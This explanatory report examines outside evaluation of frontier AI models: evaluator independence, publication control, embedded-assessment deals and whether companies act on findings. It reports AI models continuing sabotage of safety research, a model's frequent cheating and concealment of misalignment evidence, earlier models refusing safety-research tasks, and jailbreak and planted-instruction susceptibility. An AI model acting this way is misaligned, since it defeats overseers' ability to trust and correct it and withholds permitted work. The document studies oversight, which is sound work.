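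A randomised trial later tested the point in dispute more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

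The trial supports OpenAI's original view that a high score on hard questions does not establish that a model gives novices much practical help. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those available by the end of 2026.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Some models have almost no self-assessment for an outsider to dispute. When CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, DeepSeek had not published tests for biological or cyber threats comparable to those in an American system card. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could run them itself without the company's permission.

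CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than leading American ones, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, and much easier to misuse. When CAISI used a common method of getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

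DeepSeek had published some safety results that month in the journal *Nature*, rating R1's built-in safety as moderate and roughly comparable to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It said the model became considerably safer with the company's filters. The two accounts differ partly because the testers examined different things. DeepSeek's filters protect people who use its own service, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out, so CAISI's results are more relevant to a determined attacker.

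Even CAISI's figures can be misleading about danger, though. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further to remove its refusals, as OpenAI recognised with gpt-oss, so a downloadable model's abilities limit an attacker more than its refusals do. By that standard, DeepSeek's weaker results on cybersecurity tasks made it less worrying than a more capable American model would have been if it had also been available for download.

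DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed more clearly in 2026 about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the leading closed models. DeepSeek estimated about three to six months, and CAISI estimated about eight. Part of the difference could be because some of CAISI's tests used non-public questions, which no developer could have trained on. The choice of tests could explain the rest, because a model may be close to the best at mathematics and much further behind at hacking.

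CAISI's comparisons call for caution because it is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. But other researchers can download the same models and repeat the public tests, whereas with closed models like Claude they have to rely much more on the evaluator's word.

### Agreement, and outsiders who were less alarmed

Outside evaluators have often agreed with developers. OpenAI decided that GPT-5 had not reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR's tests supported that decision. METR was also reassured about the risk that the model could copy itself or sabotage its users.

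UK AISI's tests for research sabotage have also broadly supported Anthropic. The institute has Claude models do simulated work inside an AI company and looks for attempts to undermine safety research. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably tell the simulated work from records of real use. This partly answers METR's objection that models recognise artificial scenarios, though the institute warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

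In a later round that included Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI again found no case of a model starting sabotage unprompted. The institute also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way when they took over the work. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. A developer that reported only the first result would have been accurate but would have omitted the more troubling one.

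The institute and Anthropic also had different experiences with earlier Claude models, which sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic said these refusals had not been a significant obstacle in its own work, but acknowledged that they were especially common in the institute's tests. Both may have been right, since they gave the models different tasks. The institute found almost no such refusals in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

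In the best-known case where the developer made the more alarming claim, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could fix their systems first. Sceptics pointed out that such an announcement also advertises a company's technology.

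The British institute tested the model that month and found an advance, but a more limited one. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended targets.

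The two accounts were compatible because Anthropic was describing how well the model found flaws in software, while the institute was measuring whether it could combine many steps into an attack on a network. The institute's later results were closer to Anthropic's more alarming account. In those tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

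This case complicates the simple conflict-of-interest argument that a developer always gains by playing down danger. Anthropic gave up immediate sales by withholding the model, but it also gained a reputation for having the most powerful one. Outside tests can also guard against exaggeration, and here one gave the public some reason to believe a claim that many had suspected was marketing.

### Why the published cases are a biased sample

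These cases can't establish how often outside evaluators disagree with developers. A disagreement becomes public only if the developer lets an evaluator examine the model, the evaluator finds a problem, the two fail to resolve it privately, and their agreement allows the evaluator to publish. Models that anyone can download are an exception, which is why CAISI could publish on DeepSeek without asking the developer.

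The companies that allow the most scrutiny will therefore seem to attract the most criticism. Most of the cases above involve Anthropic, largely because it has let METR publish detailed objections to its reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hardly appear, but that is only weak evidence that outsiders agree with them. Apollo's advice about Opus 4 is public only because Anthropic published it. If a company quietly fixed or dropped a model after similar advice, the public might never find out.

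Review before publication also removes disagreements, often for good reasons. METR's list of issues with the 2025 sabotage report shrank by about half as Anthropic corrected its text and answered questions. The final version shows how many issues there were, but not what each one was. For Opus 4.6, METR published reviews of both the original and the revised report, and a list of the issues it had removed. Few other evaluations show as clearly what an outside reviewer thought before the developer responded.

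Developers may also have the power to stop publication. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's Opus 4.6 review and the October 2026 review of the misalignment section, but it vetoed neither. METR reworded one minor point in its review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to the October review after feedback but did not alter any conclusion. This is reassuring about the published reviews, but readers could not have the same reassurance about a review that a company had blocked. An evaluator who knows that a veto exists might also soften a criticism without being asked.

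Redaction can leave a disagreement visible but hide the reasons for it, as happened with METR's assessment of research speed.

Outside evaluators sometimes cannot dispute a developer's assessment because it is not specific enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. If a company says only that it tested a model extensively and found the risk acceptable, an outsider can doubt it but has little to contradict. Anthropic's reports contained many pages of numbered claims, so METR had much more to dispute.

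The bias could also make disagreement look more common than it is. Journalists are more likely to report a warning than an agreement, and evaluators may not think tests that found nothing are worth writing up. Suppose outsiders disagree with the developer in 30 of 100 evaluations. If half of the agreements but only a fifth of the disagreements become public, readers will see 35 agreements and 6 disagreements, and the rate of disagreement will look like 15%. If a fifth of the agreements and half of the disagreements become public, they will see 14 agreements and 15 disagreements, and the rate will look like 52%.

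To estimate the true rate of disagreement, researchers would need a list of every outside evaluation developers arranged, including those that ended early or produced no publication. California's reporting rule provides a small part of this information. The rule would help more if it also required developers to say whether any evaluator had objected and whether they had asked for changes before the evaluator published.

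## Whether outside evaluators are independent of the companies they test

An evaluator can depend on the developer it is judging in several ways. The developer may pay the evaluator, control its access to models, have a veto over what it publishes, or share staff, friendships and beliefs with it. An evaluator can be free of one kind of dependence but not others. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but as recently as June 2026 it needed OpenAI's approval to publish a report.

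### Money

METR is not paid for its evaluations, including the one of Claude Opus 5.5. Its funding comes mainly from donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But the companies give METR free tokens, the units in which they charge customers for using a model.

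Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these rules do not make METR's finances independent. Tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so a free supply worth millions of dollars is a benefit like any other, even if METR would never resell it. An intruder who broke into METR's server in March used about $600,000 worth of tokens in three weeks, and a year's supply at that rate would cost about $10 million. After its recent fundraising, METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens and end this form of dependence.

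Gyges also links some of METR's donations to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR grew. METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent income includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

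METR bans donations from the companies' employees, but an investor in Anthropic could still contribute through a foundation. Such a donation would put less pressure on METR than a fee from Anthropic, because investors are only indirectly connected to any particular report. The pressure would be greater if METR relied on a few such donors.

Commercial evaluators have a more direct interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so Anthropic will help fund the capacity to evaluate its own models. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and it can expect more of that work if customers trust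 the models.

In October Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, though many small evaluators might not be. But Accenture's evaluators work in a unit that may come to rely heavily on Anthropic, and their careers could suffer if the partnership ended.

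Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being tested. This rule covers an employee who owns shares, but it cannot remove the conflict of interest that arises when the evaluator itself needs further contracts from that organisation.

### Access

METR would find it harder to replace its access to models than its funding, because it can look for another donor but only Anthropic can let it test an unreleased Claude model. Gyges expects METR's staff to keep in mind that Anthropic can ask them to leave if they cause trouble.

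METR says its reliance on good working relationships with AI companies affected its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR said it still stood by its conclusions. A reader commented on METR's explanation that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs to be evaluated.

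These admissions are unusually good evidence, since METR gained nothing by making them. They suggest that METR's dependence on companies for access had a moderate effect. Leaving out claims it could not defend was ordinary caution, and METR did not report changing any conclusion. But legislators and customers would like to know which company controls its AI agents worst, and METR chose not to make that comparison easy. Allowing companies to withdraw silently could have done more damage, because one with alarming results could have left without the public ever learning that it had taken part.

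The balance may shift as companies come under more pressure to use outside evaluators. But even the yearly audits in the Illinois law will not tie a developer to any particular auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for being difficult could still lose the work.

### Control over publication

The table compares the terms of several assessments. All but the last involved METR.

| Assessment | The developer's power over what the evaluator published |
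|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Each company approved the release of its own private information, but none could approve or block the report |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Anthropic could edit METR's summary |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument (October 2026) | Anthropic could veto publication, but did not |
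| Embedded assessment at Anthropic (from October 2026) | Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but has no veto |
| Apollo Research's embedded assessment at OpenAI (from November 2026) | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo needs its confirmation to publish some of what employees say |

METR says OpenAI insisted on approving the GPT-5.6 Sol report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between learning more and publishing freely. OpenAI approved a report that described the model's frequent cheating and attempts to conceal evidence of misalignment, so its control did not keep every embarrassing finding from the public. Readers cannot tell whether METR would have written anything else without that requirement.

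The Frontier Risk Report shows that companies can share information without demanding this much control. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies told METR which details it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report itself and sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. In response to their comments, METR made only minor edits for accuracy or added information.

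METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. This was a reasonable way to keep the report readable, but readers had to trust METR's judgment of what was relevant.

Redactions can also keep information from people whose job is to scrutinise AI policy. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report on the speed of the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that Anthropic could share the report in confidence, and asked for it by December 11. This reply is strong because Anthropic had already trusted METR with the same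 material. The company might answer that a committee of politicians is more likely than METR to leak it.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which committed them to much less.

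The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they worried about trade secrets. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5. Yet in September Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI had said much the same.

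Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It acknowledged keeping a right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. This is partly justified, because new firms are likely to make more mistakes. But it also puts the tightest control on the evaluators with the least bargaining power, since new firms have the most to lose by offending an important client.

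The talks also covered whether to ban evaluators from working at two companies at once. A ban would reduce the risk that secrets reach a rival, but it would make each evaluator dependent on a single company for access. Charnock and colleagues suggest other protections, such as supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they take certain other jobs. A waiting period could also discourage evaluators from going easy on a company they hope to join.

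Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms. METR's team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and its access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

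METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege and information about the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This arrangement is much better than giving Anthropic a veto, but details of a model's design could be important evidence in an assessment of research speed, so even a narrow category might cover much of what readers need.

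### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The first assessments focus on how well models behave and OpenAI's safeguards work during training and internal use.

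Apollo has the most detailed published terms of the four. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether a model could covertly work against its developers. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess:

- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

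Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

A separate rule covers what Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish a staff member's claim only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks to meet a deadline, Apollo might confirm this from computer logs. If OpenAI declines to attest to the claim and Apollo cannot find other evidence, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

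The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer can be wrong about what another team did and a company should not have to answer published rumours. But an employee's account is most valuable when the company kept no record of what happened, and in those cases the rule lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears it. A financial auditor would also seek confirmation before relying on a manager's word, but would not normally need the company's agreement to report a problem.

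METR intends to do two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. In the second, it would repeat its stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, though the agreement for this was still preliminary. Transluce's six-week study of OpenAI's internal tests has a narrower scope.

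Goodfire, which develops tools for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), will use its own platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier that reportedly discussed a sale to its client recently is poorly placed to check that client on the public's behalf.

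### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, before either company had announced its terms with METR or Apollo, the AI Evaluator Forum published five minimum conditions for embedded assessments. More than 100 people signed them, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, so some signatories were asking for better terms for their own employers.

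The table applies the conditions to the two agreements with the clearest published terms.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Mostly met: METR takes no payment and Anthropic has no veto | Partly met: OpenAI cannot remove a finding just for being unfavourable, but the attestation rule can keep one out |
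| Several evaluators with different expertise | Partly met: SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic | Partly met: OpenAI chose four organisations, but for closely related subjects |
| Openness about methods, access and findings, with limited redactions | Mostly met: the categories are narrow and METR can criticise their use | Partly met: Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, but OpenAI can remove the supporting evidence |
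| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Doubtful: METR has its own funding, but its access is voluntary | Doubtful: OpenAI can decide not to continue after the four-month pilot |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Mostly met on paper | Not met: OpenAI selects the models, checkpoints and data |

Anthropic does better, at least with METR. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture would do worse on the first condition, which rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company. Goodfire would also have trouble with this condition if its work for OpenAI is closer to a service than an assessment.

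Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and is glad that the work is happening, but considers Altman's promise of employee-level access unfulfilled. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and may offer more access later. OpenAI employees do not have unlimited access either, and a company can reasonably start with a few well-defined projects. But the promise implied that assessors could follow unexpected leads, and if they have to ask for each new source of data, they can do this only with OpenAI's help.

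The condition on retaliation protects evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding. It does not mention the company's own employees, although evaluators depend on them to explain records and point out problems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a programme manager.

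The three fired employees published a four-page letter on October 8. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They also wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak.

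Korbak, Balesni and Wang each described a different reason that OpenAI gave for firing them. OpenAI told Korbak, but not in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and Korbak replied that talking to METR had been the job. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told Balesni that the reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which Balesni took as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied. OpenAI told Wang that the reason was opening an executive's email. Wang said the company had originally granted that access for recruiting work and that its IT department had not acted on a request to remove it.

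OpenAI rejected this account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which included keeping outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

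Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the violations in detail. A company may have good reasons not to publish an employee's misconduct, and all three former employees have an interest in defending themselves. OpenAI referred to violations "beyond" the work with an evaluator, so some of them may have concerned that work. If so, OpenAI would need to explain to its remaining staff what they may say to an evaluator.

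The former employees' fear about METR has not come true so far, since OpenAI agreed to further work with METR in November. The effect on other staff is harder to observe. An engineer who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator can stay out of trouble by answering only the question asked. Evaluators would then lose the help that makes working inside a company more useful than reading its documents. OpenAI could reduce this risk with a written rule that protects staff who answer evaluators' questions in good faith.

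### Shared staff and beliefs

Some evaluators also have personal or professional ties to developers. METR said in a disclosure quoted by Gyges that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

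Critics connect many of these people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and that METR might have to withdraw entirely under such a rule.

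METR replied to Curi that it takes no funding from the companies and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. This answers the concern that the investigator was married to a board member at the time, but leaves open what should happen now that METR has agreed to work at OpenAI again. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain, so it could keep the investigator off that work or explain why it had not.

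AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small, and that people from the companies are well qualified to evaluate models. Both points are true, and a rule excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic or OpenAI might leave few people able to do the work. Financial auditors can work under stricter rules because there are many more accountants.

Friendship with the people being judged might make an evaluator too lenient, whereas a belief that AI will cause a catastrophe might make one too quick to see danger. METR's published objections to Anthropic's reports are evidence against extreme leniency, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of shared beliefs. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which fits the fears of people who worry about AI, although METR's team had not expected that result.

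A shared outlook may most affect what evaluators choose to examine. If the staff of a company and its evaluator learned to think about AI in the same circles, they may worry about the same dangers and both overlook others. The forum's condition about differing viewpoints responds to this risk. Accenture's different background might help, but it has stronger commercial interests than METR. An evaluator with neither problem is hard to find. Musk has suggested that rival laboratories in the United States and China review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have strong incentives to exaggerate faults and learn each other's secrets.

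Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods, which they can do even if they have ties to the companies they test. Other scientists could then judge whether the conclusions follow, she argues, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She gives METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in as an example, though METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code. The remedy is limited by how much evidence the developer lets evaluators publish, so it could do little for METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic's research speed.

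### Governments as evaluators

Government testers do not need a company's money, but they answer to politicians who have their own interests in AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, which PBS calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to Curi, the White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself, so an alarming result could be politically unwelcome. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress or the public to find out whether anyone tried to influence a test.

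The centre's results may still be correct, and a president's staff have a legitimate interest in hearing about a dangerous model quickly. The centre could reduce suspicion by publishing its methods before a test and by giving its results to the White House and Congress at the same time.

Britain has a milder version of the problem. The government has a partnership with Anthropic that extends beyond safety testing, and White mentioned how much the company valued it in the same letter in which he refused to give the committee METR's full report. UK AISI also helps to fund METR, so their agreement about a model is slightly weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected organisations would be. Nothing suggests that the institute has tried to influence METR's findings.

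### Pooled funding

Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement with Accenture that there is no settled system for paying for independent evaluation. One possibility is that every large developer would pay into a pooled fund, and a body the developers did not control would use the money to hire evaluators. The central fund in Gujarat worked this way. The Evaluator Forum wants funding arrangements that let evaluators publish bad news without fear of losing their income, though it does not specifically ask for a pooled fund.

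The cost would be small for the largest companies. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with full access to a company's models would cost several million dollars a year, so the rest could pay for training new evaluators and developing better tests. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, would pay $500,000, which is about the price of the most limited kind of audit. The larger companies would have to subsidise anything more thorough.

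If contributions to a voluntary fund depended on revenue, one or two companies would supply most of the money and could threaten to leave after a damaging report. To reduce this risk, companies could commit to payments several years ahead, or a law could make contributions compulsory. The fund would also need trustees, and the people who know enough to choose good evaluators often have the same social ties that critics object to in the evaluators.

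Pooled funding would help most with commercial evaluators, who could then criticise a company without risking its fees. It would not have changed METR's compromises in the Frontier Risk Report, because those protected its access, not its income. A fund would address both problems if it could also decide which evaluator a company had to admit. Companies would then have to give up the right to choose their evaluators, which even the Illinois law leaves to them.

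## Whether companies act on outside findings

Even a fully independent evaluator can make no difference if the company ignores its findings. On November 18, 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published an attempt to measure how often AI companies respond to outside findings. Its researchers could find no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of 179 significant findings, or 86%. Companies did not necessarily ignore all 154, since they may have responded privately or only in part.

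### How the study counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Companies therefore cannot object that outsiders invented the standard, but a hazard that no framework mentions would not count. Of the adverse findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

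A company counted as having responded only if it took a specific measure in proportion to the finding, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to describe the measure publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. Companies met all these conditions for 25 findings.

The study also found documented effects on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these involved binding action. The 40 may be an undercount, because policymakers usually draw on many studies and seldom credit a particular one. The count of binding actions is less likely to be too low, because binding decisions are officially recorded, but many of the findings were too recent to have led to a law.

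### What the 86% can show

The study could detect a company's response to a finding only if the company described it publicly and credited the outsider. It detected such responses to about 14% of significant findings. The share that companies acted on can't be determined from this figure alone, because it depends on how often they documented their actions in this way. If they documented every action, they acted on about 14% of the findings. If they documented half, they acted on 28%, and if they documented a fifth, they acted on 70%.

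Companies have reasons to fix a problem quietly. Describing the flaw could help attackers find similar ones, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own tests missed it. A company might also retire the model before anyone writes about the repair. Academics wrote some of the reports, and the company may never have read them.

Contracts can keep both a problem and its fix out of public view. In excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with evaluators, anything evaluators discover by using an unreleased model is confidential, and they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. If an evaluator found a flaw in an early checkpoint and OpenAI fixed it before launch, neither event might appear in the 449 reports. The study would then capture a larger share of the problems that companies left alone than of those they fixed early. But contracts could equally have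 kept out alarming findings that nobody acted on.

The result also depends on the coding rules, because "specific" and "proportionate" both require judgment. A company might retrain its next model to resist a whole class of attacks, which could fix the reported flaw without being a specific response to it. But disagreements about coding would probably not overturn the result. If the researchers had misjudged a fifth of the 154 findings they coded as lacking a response, about 69% of the 179 would still lack one. Undisclosed fixes could change the result much more.

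The 25 responses may also include some that failed, because the study's definition requires only a company's own account of a measure, not independent confirmation that it worked.

The researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The study therefore shows that the public usually cannot tell whether a company dealt with a serious finding. It is weaker evidence that companies did nothing, although silence is still some evidence of inaction, because a company that has fixed a serious flaw can often win some credit by saying so. Researchers could learn more by repeating the original tests on the models that are still available. If an attack from 2025 still works, the company has not fixed the flaw, regardless of what it has published.

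### The gpt-oss recommendations

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it responded when outsiders reviewed its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, its downloadable model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper describing the tests and non-public details of the training data, and could question its authors for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

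OpenAI's rules for the review help explain why it adopted so many of the urgent recommendations. According to METR's own account (2025), a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the rules had also covered mitigations (measures to reduce the danger), but the final one did not. METR suggested one anyway, as a low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The adoption rate cannot be compared directly with the Belfer figure, because OpenAI had requested METR's advice and set the terms for it, while the Belfer figure covers hazards that outsiders found in models.

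Several of METR's 17 recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a model's score on it could determine whether OpenAI classed the model as "High" for biological risk. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability and for training data that more closely resembled the test.

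OpenAI did both. It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and trained its worst-case version of gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors. It also built a similar test from unpublished procedures, which the models could not have seen in training. The worst-case version still scored below the experts on both tests, and OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that it had not reached the High capability threshold. Nothing in the public record suggests that the review changed the decision to release gpt-oss, but the review gave that decision better support.

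The model card gives reasons for declining the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt:

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to give the model several tries at each task and keep the best one, across all the tests. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- A reviewer wanted ProtocolQA removed from the thresholds because it represented real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety information, and said wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
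- A reviewer proposed a comparison meant to show how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless substitute questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

The last reason is the most convincing, because it rests on an earlier result that someone could check. The reason for keeping ProtocolQA is also sensible, since dropping an imperfect test without a replacement would have left a gap. The reply about repeated tries is weaker, because the only way to know how much extra elicitation would add is to do it. The card doesn't explain why OpenAI declined the other eight recommendations, although METR says it received reasons for those of its own that were declined.

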